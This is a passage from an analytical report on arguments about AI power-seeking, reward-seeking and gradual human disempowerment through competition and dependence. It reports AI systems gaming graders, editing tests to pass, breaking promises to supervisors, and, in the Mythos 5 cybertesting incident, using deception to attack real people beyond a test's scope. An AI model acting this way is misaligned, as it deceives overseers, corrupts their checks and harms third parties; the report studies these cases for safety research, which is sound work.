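Many real choices don't fit any of these patterns, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, leaving each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose A, which lets it rule out the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a one in four chance of getting that outcome instead of one in nine. Neither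 option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing the agent's goals.

The result is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can largely satisfy almost any set of values. The theorem may be of little predictive use where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky. Carlsmith reached much the same condition by looking at incentives, so in both analyses a great deal depends on how much power a system could realistically get.

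One person can have power in Tarsney's sense, like Bales's power-to, without anyone else having less. If friends ordering a pizza will all accept whatever any of them suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power over others becomes useful when they want something different and won't defer, so an AI system would have a reason to disempower people only if they hindered its goal.

Tarsney therefore supports the first of Thorstad's three claims and, under his assumptions, part of the second. He does not argue for the third. Nor does he argue that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, so he does not answer Thorstad's main objection. He remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but he does not estimate that chance. Estimating it would require finding out what goals training produces.

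### Whether training gives models goals of their own

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

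In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking by changing what the models believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on versions with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour of an AI system in them. The model counted as reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies' behaviour diverged, each towards what it believed the grader wanted.

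They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The first choices were trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run, so later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

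A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the first condition, the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, so the late version usually went against what it had learned its developers wanted. In some transcripts it wrote out its reasoning, including its plan to make the promise and then break it.

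Dung's distinction between habitual and goal-directed control helps to interpret this. A system under habitual control repeats actions that were rewarded in the past. A system under goal-directed control represents outcomes and how its actions lead to them, so it can change its actions when it learns of a new way to reach the same outcome. If the model had merely picked up a habit of breaking promises, its behaviour should not have depended much on what the grader wanted. The late version's behaviour depended on this heavily, which suggests that it was pursuing the grader's approval as a goal.

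That is the best evidence here of internal motivation, meaning a goal that didn't just come from a user's instruction. Jaeger would trace the goal back to the engineers who set up the training, and he would be right about its origin. But people didn't choose the process that gave them their drives either, and in this case the engineers didn't intend the goal and the model pursued it against their wishes.

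The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not test the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks before and after. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. This matters for instrumental convergence because the second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. The experiment does not show that any version of o3 sought power.

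Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in two models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained the models on coding problems, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The size of the effect varied greatly between them. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

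In theory, reward-seeking might also spread because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model of training to predict that more diverse training makes such reasoning more likely. If the training is diverse enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate in the model even when it is very rare at the start. If the prediction holds, developers who train AI systems on a wider range of tasks to make them more useful may also make them more reward-seeking. But the prediction comes from a toy model, and does not show that any existing system has a goal of its own.

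### Harmful means to an assigned goal

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model used deception to try to attack real people through software they relied on. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

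The institute's researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

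The model seems to have been pursuing the goal its testers gave it, though it used means they had not approved. We can explain what it did without supposing that it wanted power, or anything else beyond the data. In Carlsmith's terms, its inhibitions about the path were too weak. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes for the attack on Hugging Face, and he could fairly make the same complaint about a test with open internet access. But he also expected designers to build effective safeguards against harming people into machines' objectives, and whatever training Mythos 5 had received did not stop it in these runs.

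The incident also weakens Thorstad's appeal to language models' moral understanding. GPT-4o could explain why giving everyone tumours would be wrong, but Mythos 5 could also recognise that an attack would harm real people, and it often attacked anyway. Thorstad can still reply that attacking a few people is very far from trying to disempower humanity, and that nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

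### What remains of the claim that AI has no motivation

The sceptic's second premise was that AI systems have no motivation of their own. This is false if it means that they do not pursue goals. If it means that all their goals come from instructions, the o3 results are evidence against it, but only for unreleased versions of one model in a narrow set of tasks. If it means that they have no drive to dominate, none of this evidence refutes it, and Zador and LeCun may well be right.

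But only the last of these claims still holds up, and it is the least reassuring. An AI system could harm people in pursuit of an ordinary goal, as Mythos 5 might have done. To expect a catastrophe, one must also think that such a system could gain a great deal of power and that its other motives would not restrain it. A sceptic could argue more convincingly that AI systems will not get the chance to gain that much power, but that depends on how well people secure and supervise them and on how much power people choose to give them.

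## The view that competition can displace people without anyone intending it

How much power AI systems get depends on choices that firms, governments and individuals make in competition with one another. People who hold the structural view think this competition could push humans out of most important decisions, even if no AI system seeks power and nobody wants that result. A manager who would rather keep human staff may replace them with AI anyway because a rival already has.

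### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would come from a malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise. In one of the two alternatives he described, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, so goals that are hard to measure lose out. For example, an AI that a police force uses to reduce reported crimes might do so by suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the arrangement would become too complex to correct without more AI, which would itself be pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano expected any state that slowed this process to fall behind economically and militarily.

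In his other scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way for them to get it. They behave well until an event such as a war or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once. This scenario is closer to instrumental convergence than to the structural view. The AI systems in the measurement scenario also pursue goals, so Christiano does not show that systems with no agency could cause a catastrophe. But people chose those goals, and the harm comes from the combined effect of many systems pursuing them.

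In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch put less weight on the goals of any particular system. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain the outcomes of such processes better than the actions of particular firms do.

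Critch illustrates the idea with several versions of a story about a "production web". In one version, companies first automate their managers, and in another they start with their engineers. Either way, companies that automate less fall behind, and the automated ones trade more and more with each other. In a third version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. In every version, the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

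These are stories, and Critch could have written one in which the countries agree on a common rule. They make it plausible that competition would lead companies to automate, but competition alone doesn't explain why they end in extinction. Shareholders need drinking water too, so automated companies that did what their shareholders wanted would presumably not destroy it. Critch gets to extinction by supposing that the companies' real objectives emerged from training and that nobody can inspect them. That is a failure to align AI systems with their owners' wishes, which is a separate problem from competition, though competition can make it more likely or harder to correct.

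### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain how people could lose control even if each AI system does what its user asks. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly, though far from always, produce outcomes that people want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have always needed people to function, and so have had to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society that could do without its people.

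| Domain | What it has needed from people | What people have gained from this | How AI could end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and the spending that wages pay for | Wages, and products made to suit them | AI does the work, and income no longer goes mainly to workers |
| Culture | Attention, and people to create ideas and pass them on | Some protection from very harmful ideas, which tended to die out with the communities that held them | AI systems create, select and spread ideas |
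| States | Taxes, soldiers, officials and widespread consent | Schools, political rights, and officials who can refuse an order | AI profits supply the taxes, and AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers |

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the customer earned the money doing another useful job. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too. If it does, wages will make up a smaller share of income, and workers will have less influence over what the economy produces.

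Firms have several reasons to make this change. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The law adds costs to human labour, such as minimum wages and social security contributions, that have few equivalents for AI. Once firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, as with the dispatchers in the invented city. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise during the earlier stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete. If the real economy behaved this way, good wages would be weak evidence of safety.

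In culture, displacement would change which ideas spread. A practice that ruined its followers used to have trouble surviving, because it needed living people to pass it on. An idea that AI systems can pass on by themselves does not. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users made it famous, articles about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. It also spread through people who found it interesting, so it only partly illustrates culture that no longer needs people.

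Displacement could also happen in a more ordinary way, through people who work with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI systems whose output expresses values the people don't hold. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone, they could still win most of the work. A newspaper might then publish articles that none of its editors would have written, because it can no longer afford to have them write their own.

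States have depended on people for more than votes. A government funded by taxes has a reason to want productive citizens, and one that needs a large army has a reason to keep potential soldiers loyal. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd. Automated police would remove that check, and a government that could predict protests might stop them before they began.

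Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument with the example of rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by sources such as oil and therefore depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on subsidies and public jobs for citizens. Those two countries are better evidence that people can live comfortably with little say in how they are governed. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it already was one when it found the oil. But its government still needs its citizens' taxes and labour, so Norway does not show what would happen if a government stopped needing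 them.

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay wealthy but lose their share of influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable in an otherwise rich economy. Job loss alone would not be enough to cause this, since a state could give people enough income to compete for land and energy.

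### How losses in one domain could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state might not protect people if the economy stopped doing so, because institutions can influence each other harmfully as easily as helpfully. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to lobby against limits on automation, and would have more money to do it with as automation advanced.

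Even a successful remedy may move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. People can now afford food, but they depend on the government for it, and the government no longer needs their taxes. This makes them easier to ignore, and the government can also use its control of their income to pressure them. Similarly, a state that restricts harmful AI-generated media gains more control over what its citizens see.

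Competition between countries adds to the pressure to replace people, because a country that keeps them in charge of its economy or army may become weaker than one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect taxes and requirements for human oversight to be mainly stopgaps. They also think companies will try harder to get round a rule the more it costs them.

The claim that influence spreads between domains is convincing, but it does not settle whether that spread will worsen imbalances or correct them. Workers in nineteenth-century Britain had less money than factory owners, yet political influence helped to correct this imbalance when Parliament limited working hours. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these workers were still protected because factory owners and the army needed them. That is a fair answer, but it also means that we can learn little from history about how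 people would fare without that protection.

### The premises that are empirical

At least four of the premises in this argument are empirical:

1. AI will be able to do nearly all the work and thinking that institutions need, at a lower cost than people.
2. Institutions have served people largely because they needed them, and laws or moral beliefs would not be enough on their own.
3. People who are no longer needed will lose influence even if they still vote and own property.
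4. Losses in one domain will spread faster than people can use the other domains to correct them.

The claim about cost is the easiest to check as AI develops. Progress over the last two years has made it more plausible for mathematics and software, but work that requires physical skill or personal trust may be different.

The claim about need is harder to test because need, law and moral belief have usually supported the same policies. Countries often extended political rights when they needed soldiers or educated workers, but they also support people with severe disabilities and the very old, whose labour they do not need. These groups benefit from the votes and affection of people who are still needed, so their treatment is only weak evidence of what would happen if almost nobody were needed.

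On property, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, but it gives less reason to expect absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats remained rich. Their power also went to other people. The owners of AI companies might likewise keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs, which would be a different danger from humanity as a whole losing control.

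The further claim that losing influence would be a catastrophe even for people who live well is a value judgement, but evidence could still show whether the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation would not permanently disempower people unless they also had no realistic way to restore their influence. Whether people would correct course before losing the means to do so is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted.

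### An invented market

A simple calculation shows how competition could displace people without anyone aiming at it. Suppose that some firms in an industry delegate every decision to AI, and the rest keep people in charge. The delegating firms start with 10% of the market, so the ratio of their size to the rest is 10 to 90, or 1/9. Because they decide faster and more cheaply, this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 a year. After *t* years the ratio is

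*r* = (1/9) × 1.2^*t*

and the delegating firms' share of the market is *r*/(1 + *r*). They pass half the market shortly after year 12. Their share is about 41% after 10 years and 81% after 20.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Human-run firms may fail to attract customers, or their owners may notice the change and start to delegate too. A manager who refuses to delegate on principle will slow the change in only one firm, and that firm will shrink.

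The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| Yearly change in the ratio | Delegating firms' share after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 41% | 81% |
| × 1.05 | 15% | 23% |
| × 1 (no advantage) | 10% | 10% |
| × 0.9 (a disadvantage) | 4% | 1% |

The law could reduce the delegating firms' advantage by taxing AI use, or by requiring a qualified person to make certain decisions and accept liability for them. Customers could reduce it by paying more to have a human doctor or to have a person assess their insurance claim. If either removed the advantage at the start, the delegating firms would stay at 10%.

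If a law removed the advantage only after ten years, the delegating firms would keep their 41%, because firms that compete on equal terms keep the shares they already have. To reverse the change, human-run firms would need an advantage of their own. With a factor of 0.9 from year 10 onwards, the delegating firms would fall back to about 19% by year 20. This assumes that the other firms could still find people to run them, and that firms can stop using an AI system at no cost, which may not be true. The law would also have to cover imports, or foreign firms that delegate could take the market instead.

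The example can't show that delegating everything is profitable, because it assumes this. A firm might do best by delegating pricing and stock control while people still choose its strategy, and competition would then favour that mixture. A firm's market share also doesn't measure how much influence people have lost, because the delegating firms may still have human owners who can replace the AI or change its instructions.

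Real markets may also change less smoothly. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms may gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-machine and all-human firms, a small improvement in AI can make the machine firms cheaper and wipe out the human ones. People watching such an industry would see little change until shortly before the human firms collapsed.

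Firms might even follow this path when it leaves all of them worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models identical firms in one sector to examine whether competition leads them to automate more than is good for them collectively. The problem is worst in industries with many small firms. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm $20,000 a year, but the worker then has less to spend, which costs the industry $30,000 in profit. A firm with no competitors would bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. If 100 equal firms share the loss, the firm that replaces the worker loses only $300, so it goes ahead. When they all do the same, each firm loses more from the others' decisions than it saves from its own.

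Selection can also favour traits that nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents based on language models, each with slightly different instructions, earned money by answering arithmetic questions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. One market rewarded accuracy and the other rewarded short processing. The agents evolved differently in the two markets and developed undesirable traits that the markets did not directly reward. The experiment was far simpler than a real economy, but it shows that selection can produce such traits even in a very basic market.

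Selection may sometimes protect people. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models individuals who use no AI, use AI to complement their skills, or use it as a substitute for them. In the model, both kinds of AI user do better than people who use none, but people who use AI as a complement cannot stop substitution from spreading among them. The proposed safeguard is competition between groups, because a group whose members keep their skills may outperform one whose members lose them. Harmful customs used to disappear in a similar way, along with the communities that practised them. Group competition would help only if the groups that lost their skills failed soon enough for others to notice and avoid copying them.

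### Whether AI was replacing people in 2026

The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It found no widespread job losses across the economy. But by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

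Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that another analysis attributed up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy. But the gap kept growing well after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly complements workers.

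*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023, comparing each firm's employment with the path it was already on. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind that path than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it again came from less hiring, with few signs of layoffs. These firms were too small to affect total employment in the economy much.

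In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) reports the opposite pattern in the United States. Economists at Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, combined its spending data with workforce records for more than 21,000 firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their staff by about 10% over two years, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light users of AI showed no significant change. The heavy spenders were already larger and growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI, so whatever made them successful may explain part of the difference.

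In a simulated labour market, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds that cheaper AI can reduce displacement, because it leads firms to expand and hire more people. This is a serious objection to the assumption that cheaper machines must mean fewer human jobs. It is a weaker objection to the structural view, because a growing firm can employ more people while leaving more of its decisions to AI. If heavy users of AI grow faster than other firms, that is roughly what we would expect from the invented market.

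None of these studies measured who makes the decisions inside firms, which matters more for loss of control than how many people the firms employ. A company could halve its staff while its directors kept full control, or keep all its staff and let AI decide what they do. The employment data are therefore early evidence that firms sometimes prefer AI to new workers, but not yet that people are losing influence over the economy.

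### Why markets and bureaucracies can look purposeful

When frost destroys part of a coffee harvest, the price rises, some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more. Supply recovers much as it would if someone had planned it, but each person only responded to a price. Critch calls this sort of arrangement a control loop. In the invented market, a firm that put people back in charge would have higher costs and lose customers, so competition would again reduce the share of decisions made by people, even though no one opposed the firm's change.

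This view is the most direct challenge to the causal reading of the sceptic's argument, which holds that a loss of control lasts only if an agent defends it. A sceptic could reply that the market is full of agents, including owners who lobby for automation. That is true, but the owners are defending their profits, and most of them may regret the wider result. They would have those motives even if AI systems had no drives of their own.

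The same thing can happen in a bureaucracy. Suppose a benefits office's budget depends on how many cases it closes, and officials who close cases quickly get promoted and train their successors. After some years, the office might reject most complicated applications, although none of its staff wants to deny anyone help. A new director would face the same budget rule and probably get the same results. Replacing the officials with AI systems designed to close cases might make the problem worse, because the systems wouldn't act sympathetically toward applicants unless someone had trained them to. Changing the budget rule would do more good than replacing the officials or the software.

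Critch thinks that treating such processes as agents is not worth the confusion it would cause, though he sketches how one could. Roughly, a process might count as an agent if it spans several other agents and keeps functioning when someone interferes with one of them. By that standard, the group walking to the restaurant is an agent, and a traffic jam may be one too. This report uses a stricter definition, under which an agent chooses actions based on a picture of the world. A market has no such picture beyond those of the people, firms and machines that trade in it.

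A company or a ministry is closer to being an agent than a market is, because it keeps records, makes forecasts and follows plans that outlast any employee. Calling a tobacco company an agent helps us predict that it will fight a law before the law costs it anything, and that it will look for another way to advertise if it loses. Treating the whole tobacco market as an agent too adds no further predictions, and could lead people to look for an opponent when they should be looking for a rule to change. Makers of lead additives fought restrictions on leaded petrol, but once a ban applied to every seller, no seller lost customers to a rival by obeying it.

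## The view that dependence can sustain control without intent

Governments could ban leaded petrol partly because drivers could fill their tanks with something else. It is much harder to ban something once people cannot do without it. People who hold the dependence view think that an AI system with no aims could keep its hold on a user or an institution for this reason, even where competition doesn't force anyone to use it. Users stay without any effort by the system because leaving has become too difficult, and it gets harder the longer they stay.

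Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) defend a strong version of this view in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that AI systems can take away people's control over their own goals while doing what people intend and without seeking power. If they are right, building systems that do what their users want and have no drive to dominate would not be enough to protect that control.

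### How leaving becomes too expensive

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to schedule operations. The system predicts how long each operation will take and fills the timetable to match. It has no aim beyond accurate predictions, but its timetables tend to push patients with complicated conditions to the back of the queue. This will do harm worth 100, say in millions of dollars, which the group could avoid by going back to human schedulers. For simplicity, assume that leaving avoids the same amount of harm whenever the group does it. Leaving would cost 40 now, and the cost rises by 15% a year. After *t* years it is

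*C* = 40 × 1.15^*t*

| Year | Cost of leaving | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 61 | 39 |
| 6 | 93 | 7 |
| 7 | 106 | −6 |
| 10 | 162 | −62 |

Leaving is worthwhile through year 6 but not from year 7 onward, even though nothing has resisted it and the system still works as it did on its first day.

The scheduling system becomes harder to give up for ordinary reasons. The staff who used to do the scheduling retire. The hospital group closes an operating theatre that it used to keep free for operations that overran. The pharmacy and the ambulance service connect their own software to the timetable, and managers stop checking it. Some staff may also have grown fond of the assistant that answers their questions about the timetable.

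The group could have gained 60 by leaving at the start. It may have stayed because nobody had noticed the harm, but even a manager who knew about it might have put off leaving, because waiting from year 0 to year 1 reduces the gain by only 6. Each further year of delay reduces it by a little more, but always by less than 14, until leaving is no longer worthwhile. The group can therefore lose the whole 60 without making a large mistake in any one year.

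In year 7 the group stays because staying is the better choice, and "domination" would be an odd word for that. But the group has still lost something, because at the start it would have dropped any system whose harm exceeded 40, and by year 10 it would put up with any harm below 162. A supplier could exploit this, but the group is worse off even if nobody does. The example is also hard to fit with the causal reading of the sceptic's argument, because only the group's own decisions keep the arrangement going, and nobody defends it against people who are trying to undo it.

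The result depends on the figures. If the group had a few schedulers keep practicing, so that the cost of leaving rose by only 5% a year, leaving would be worthwhile through year 18, not counting the cost of the practice. If the harm grew as fast as the cost of leaving, leaving would always be worthwhile. The cost of leaving might also fall, for example if a newer AI system could do the same job without the fault. The group could then stop depending on this system, but it would still rely on AI.

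People who cannot leave can still complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) applies these concepts to AI services. Its literature review cites a study that found large differences in switching costs among online brokers. Another work it cites argues that customers who cannot take their data with them have less power to negotiate when prices or services change. Design therefore partly determines how fast switching costs rise.

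### Lost skills

Doctors have started to worry about what daily use of AI does to their skills. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Discomfort is weak evidence of lost skill, but two research groups have measured how well doctors work without AI after using it.

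Both studies involved colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting these growths in late 2021. Afterwards, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors were very experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

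The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, the growth that most often leads to bowel cancer. They did so in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The rate in examinations with AI was also lower than before its introduction, at 25.3%, but that difference was not significant after adjustment.

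Other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more rushed, or may have seen patients who were less likely to have adenomas. The fall was largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could be partly chance, since unusually high rates tend to drop back. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal and finds no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

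A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
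|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after giving up AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial used a different AI product and a different measure, so it was not an exact replication. More importantly, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year observational study in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced.

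The Norwegian design is more relevant to lock-in, because a hospital that leaves an AI system stops using it altogether. If doctors soon regain their skills, the temporary loss makes leaving only slightly harder. The Polish result would then show that AI influenced how attentively doctors worked, and perhaps that they had begun to depend on it. It does not show a loss of control, because the centres kept switching the software off.

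The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and everyone in that group was still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the phenomenon and that it has no established remedy. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI might even teach doctors to judge what kind of polyp they have found, because the software gives immediate feedback.

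Neither study included doctors who had learned with AI from the beginning. All the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial started. If an institution has stopped teaching a skill, its newer staff never learned it, so a few months of practice will not restore it.

### Lost spare capacity and systems built on top

An organisation has spare capacity when it keeps staff, equipment or stock that it does not need on a normal day. A reliable AI system makes this capacity look like waste, and it can be cut in a single budget, much faster than skills usually fade. The hospital group needed a free operating theatre because its human schedulers often misjudged how long operations would take. Once the timetables are accurate, a finance director can reasonably close the theatre, but the group would have to reopen it if the human schedulers came back.

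Connections to other systems also make the AI harder to replace, because they require work from people who never chose it. If the pharmacy and the ambulance service follow the AI's timetable, the group cannot replace the AI unless those services change their systems too. Each service has its own budget and reasons to wait. The group may not know everyone who relies on the timetable.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 illustrates how far such connections reach. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta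 Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not keep up with the changes.

The software that failed had no goals, and nobody intended the failure. The airline lost control for several days in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it could not reliably do what it set out to do. But the loss was neither lasting nor catastrophic. The outage is better evidence of dependence, though it is an imperfect measure of it. A sudden failure may exaggerate how hard it is to leave a system, because a company that plans to leave can prepare. It may also understate the difficulty, because people can wait out a failure of a few days but not a permanent loss.

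A few months after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that it was still retaining about 97% of its subscription revenue. This shows that a very visible failure need not make many customers leave. It doesn't prove that they were unable to leave, because some had long contracts and others probably still thought the product was good.

### Deference to what the system says

People have good reason to stop checking a system that is usually right, but then they will also miss its errors. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes how doctors can err either by distrusting AI after they see it make mistakes or by deferring to it even when their own judgment is more accurate. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Deference makes it harder to stop using a system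 because people who do not check it will not find the faults that would justify stopping.

*Who's in Charge?* reports on deference in everyday life, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. For example, a user might repeatedly ask Claude who is right in a marital quarrel and accept every verdict.

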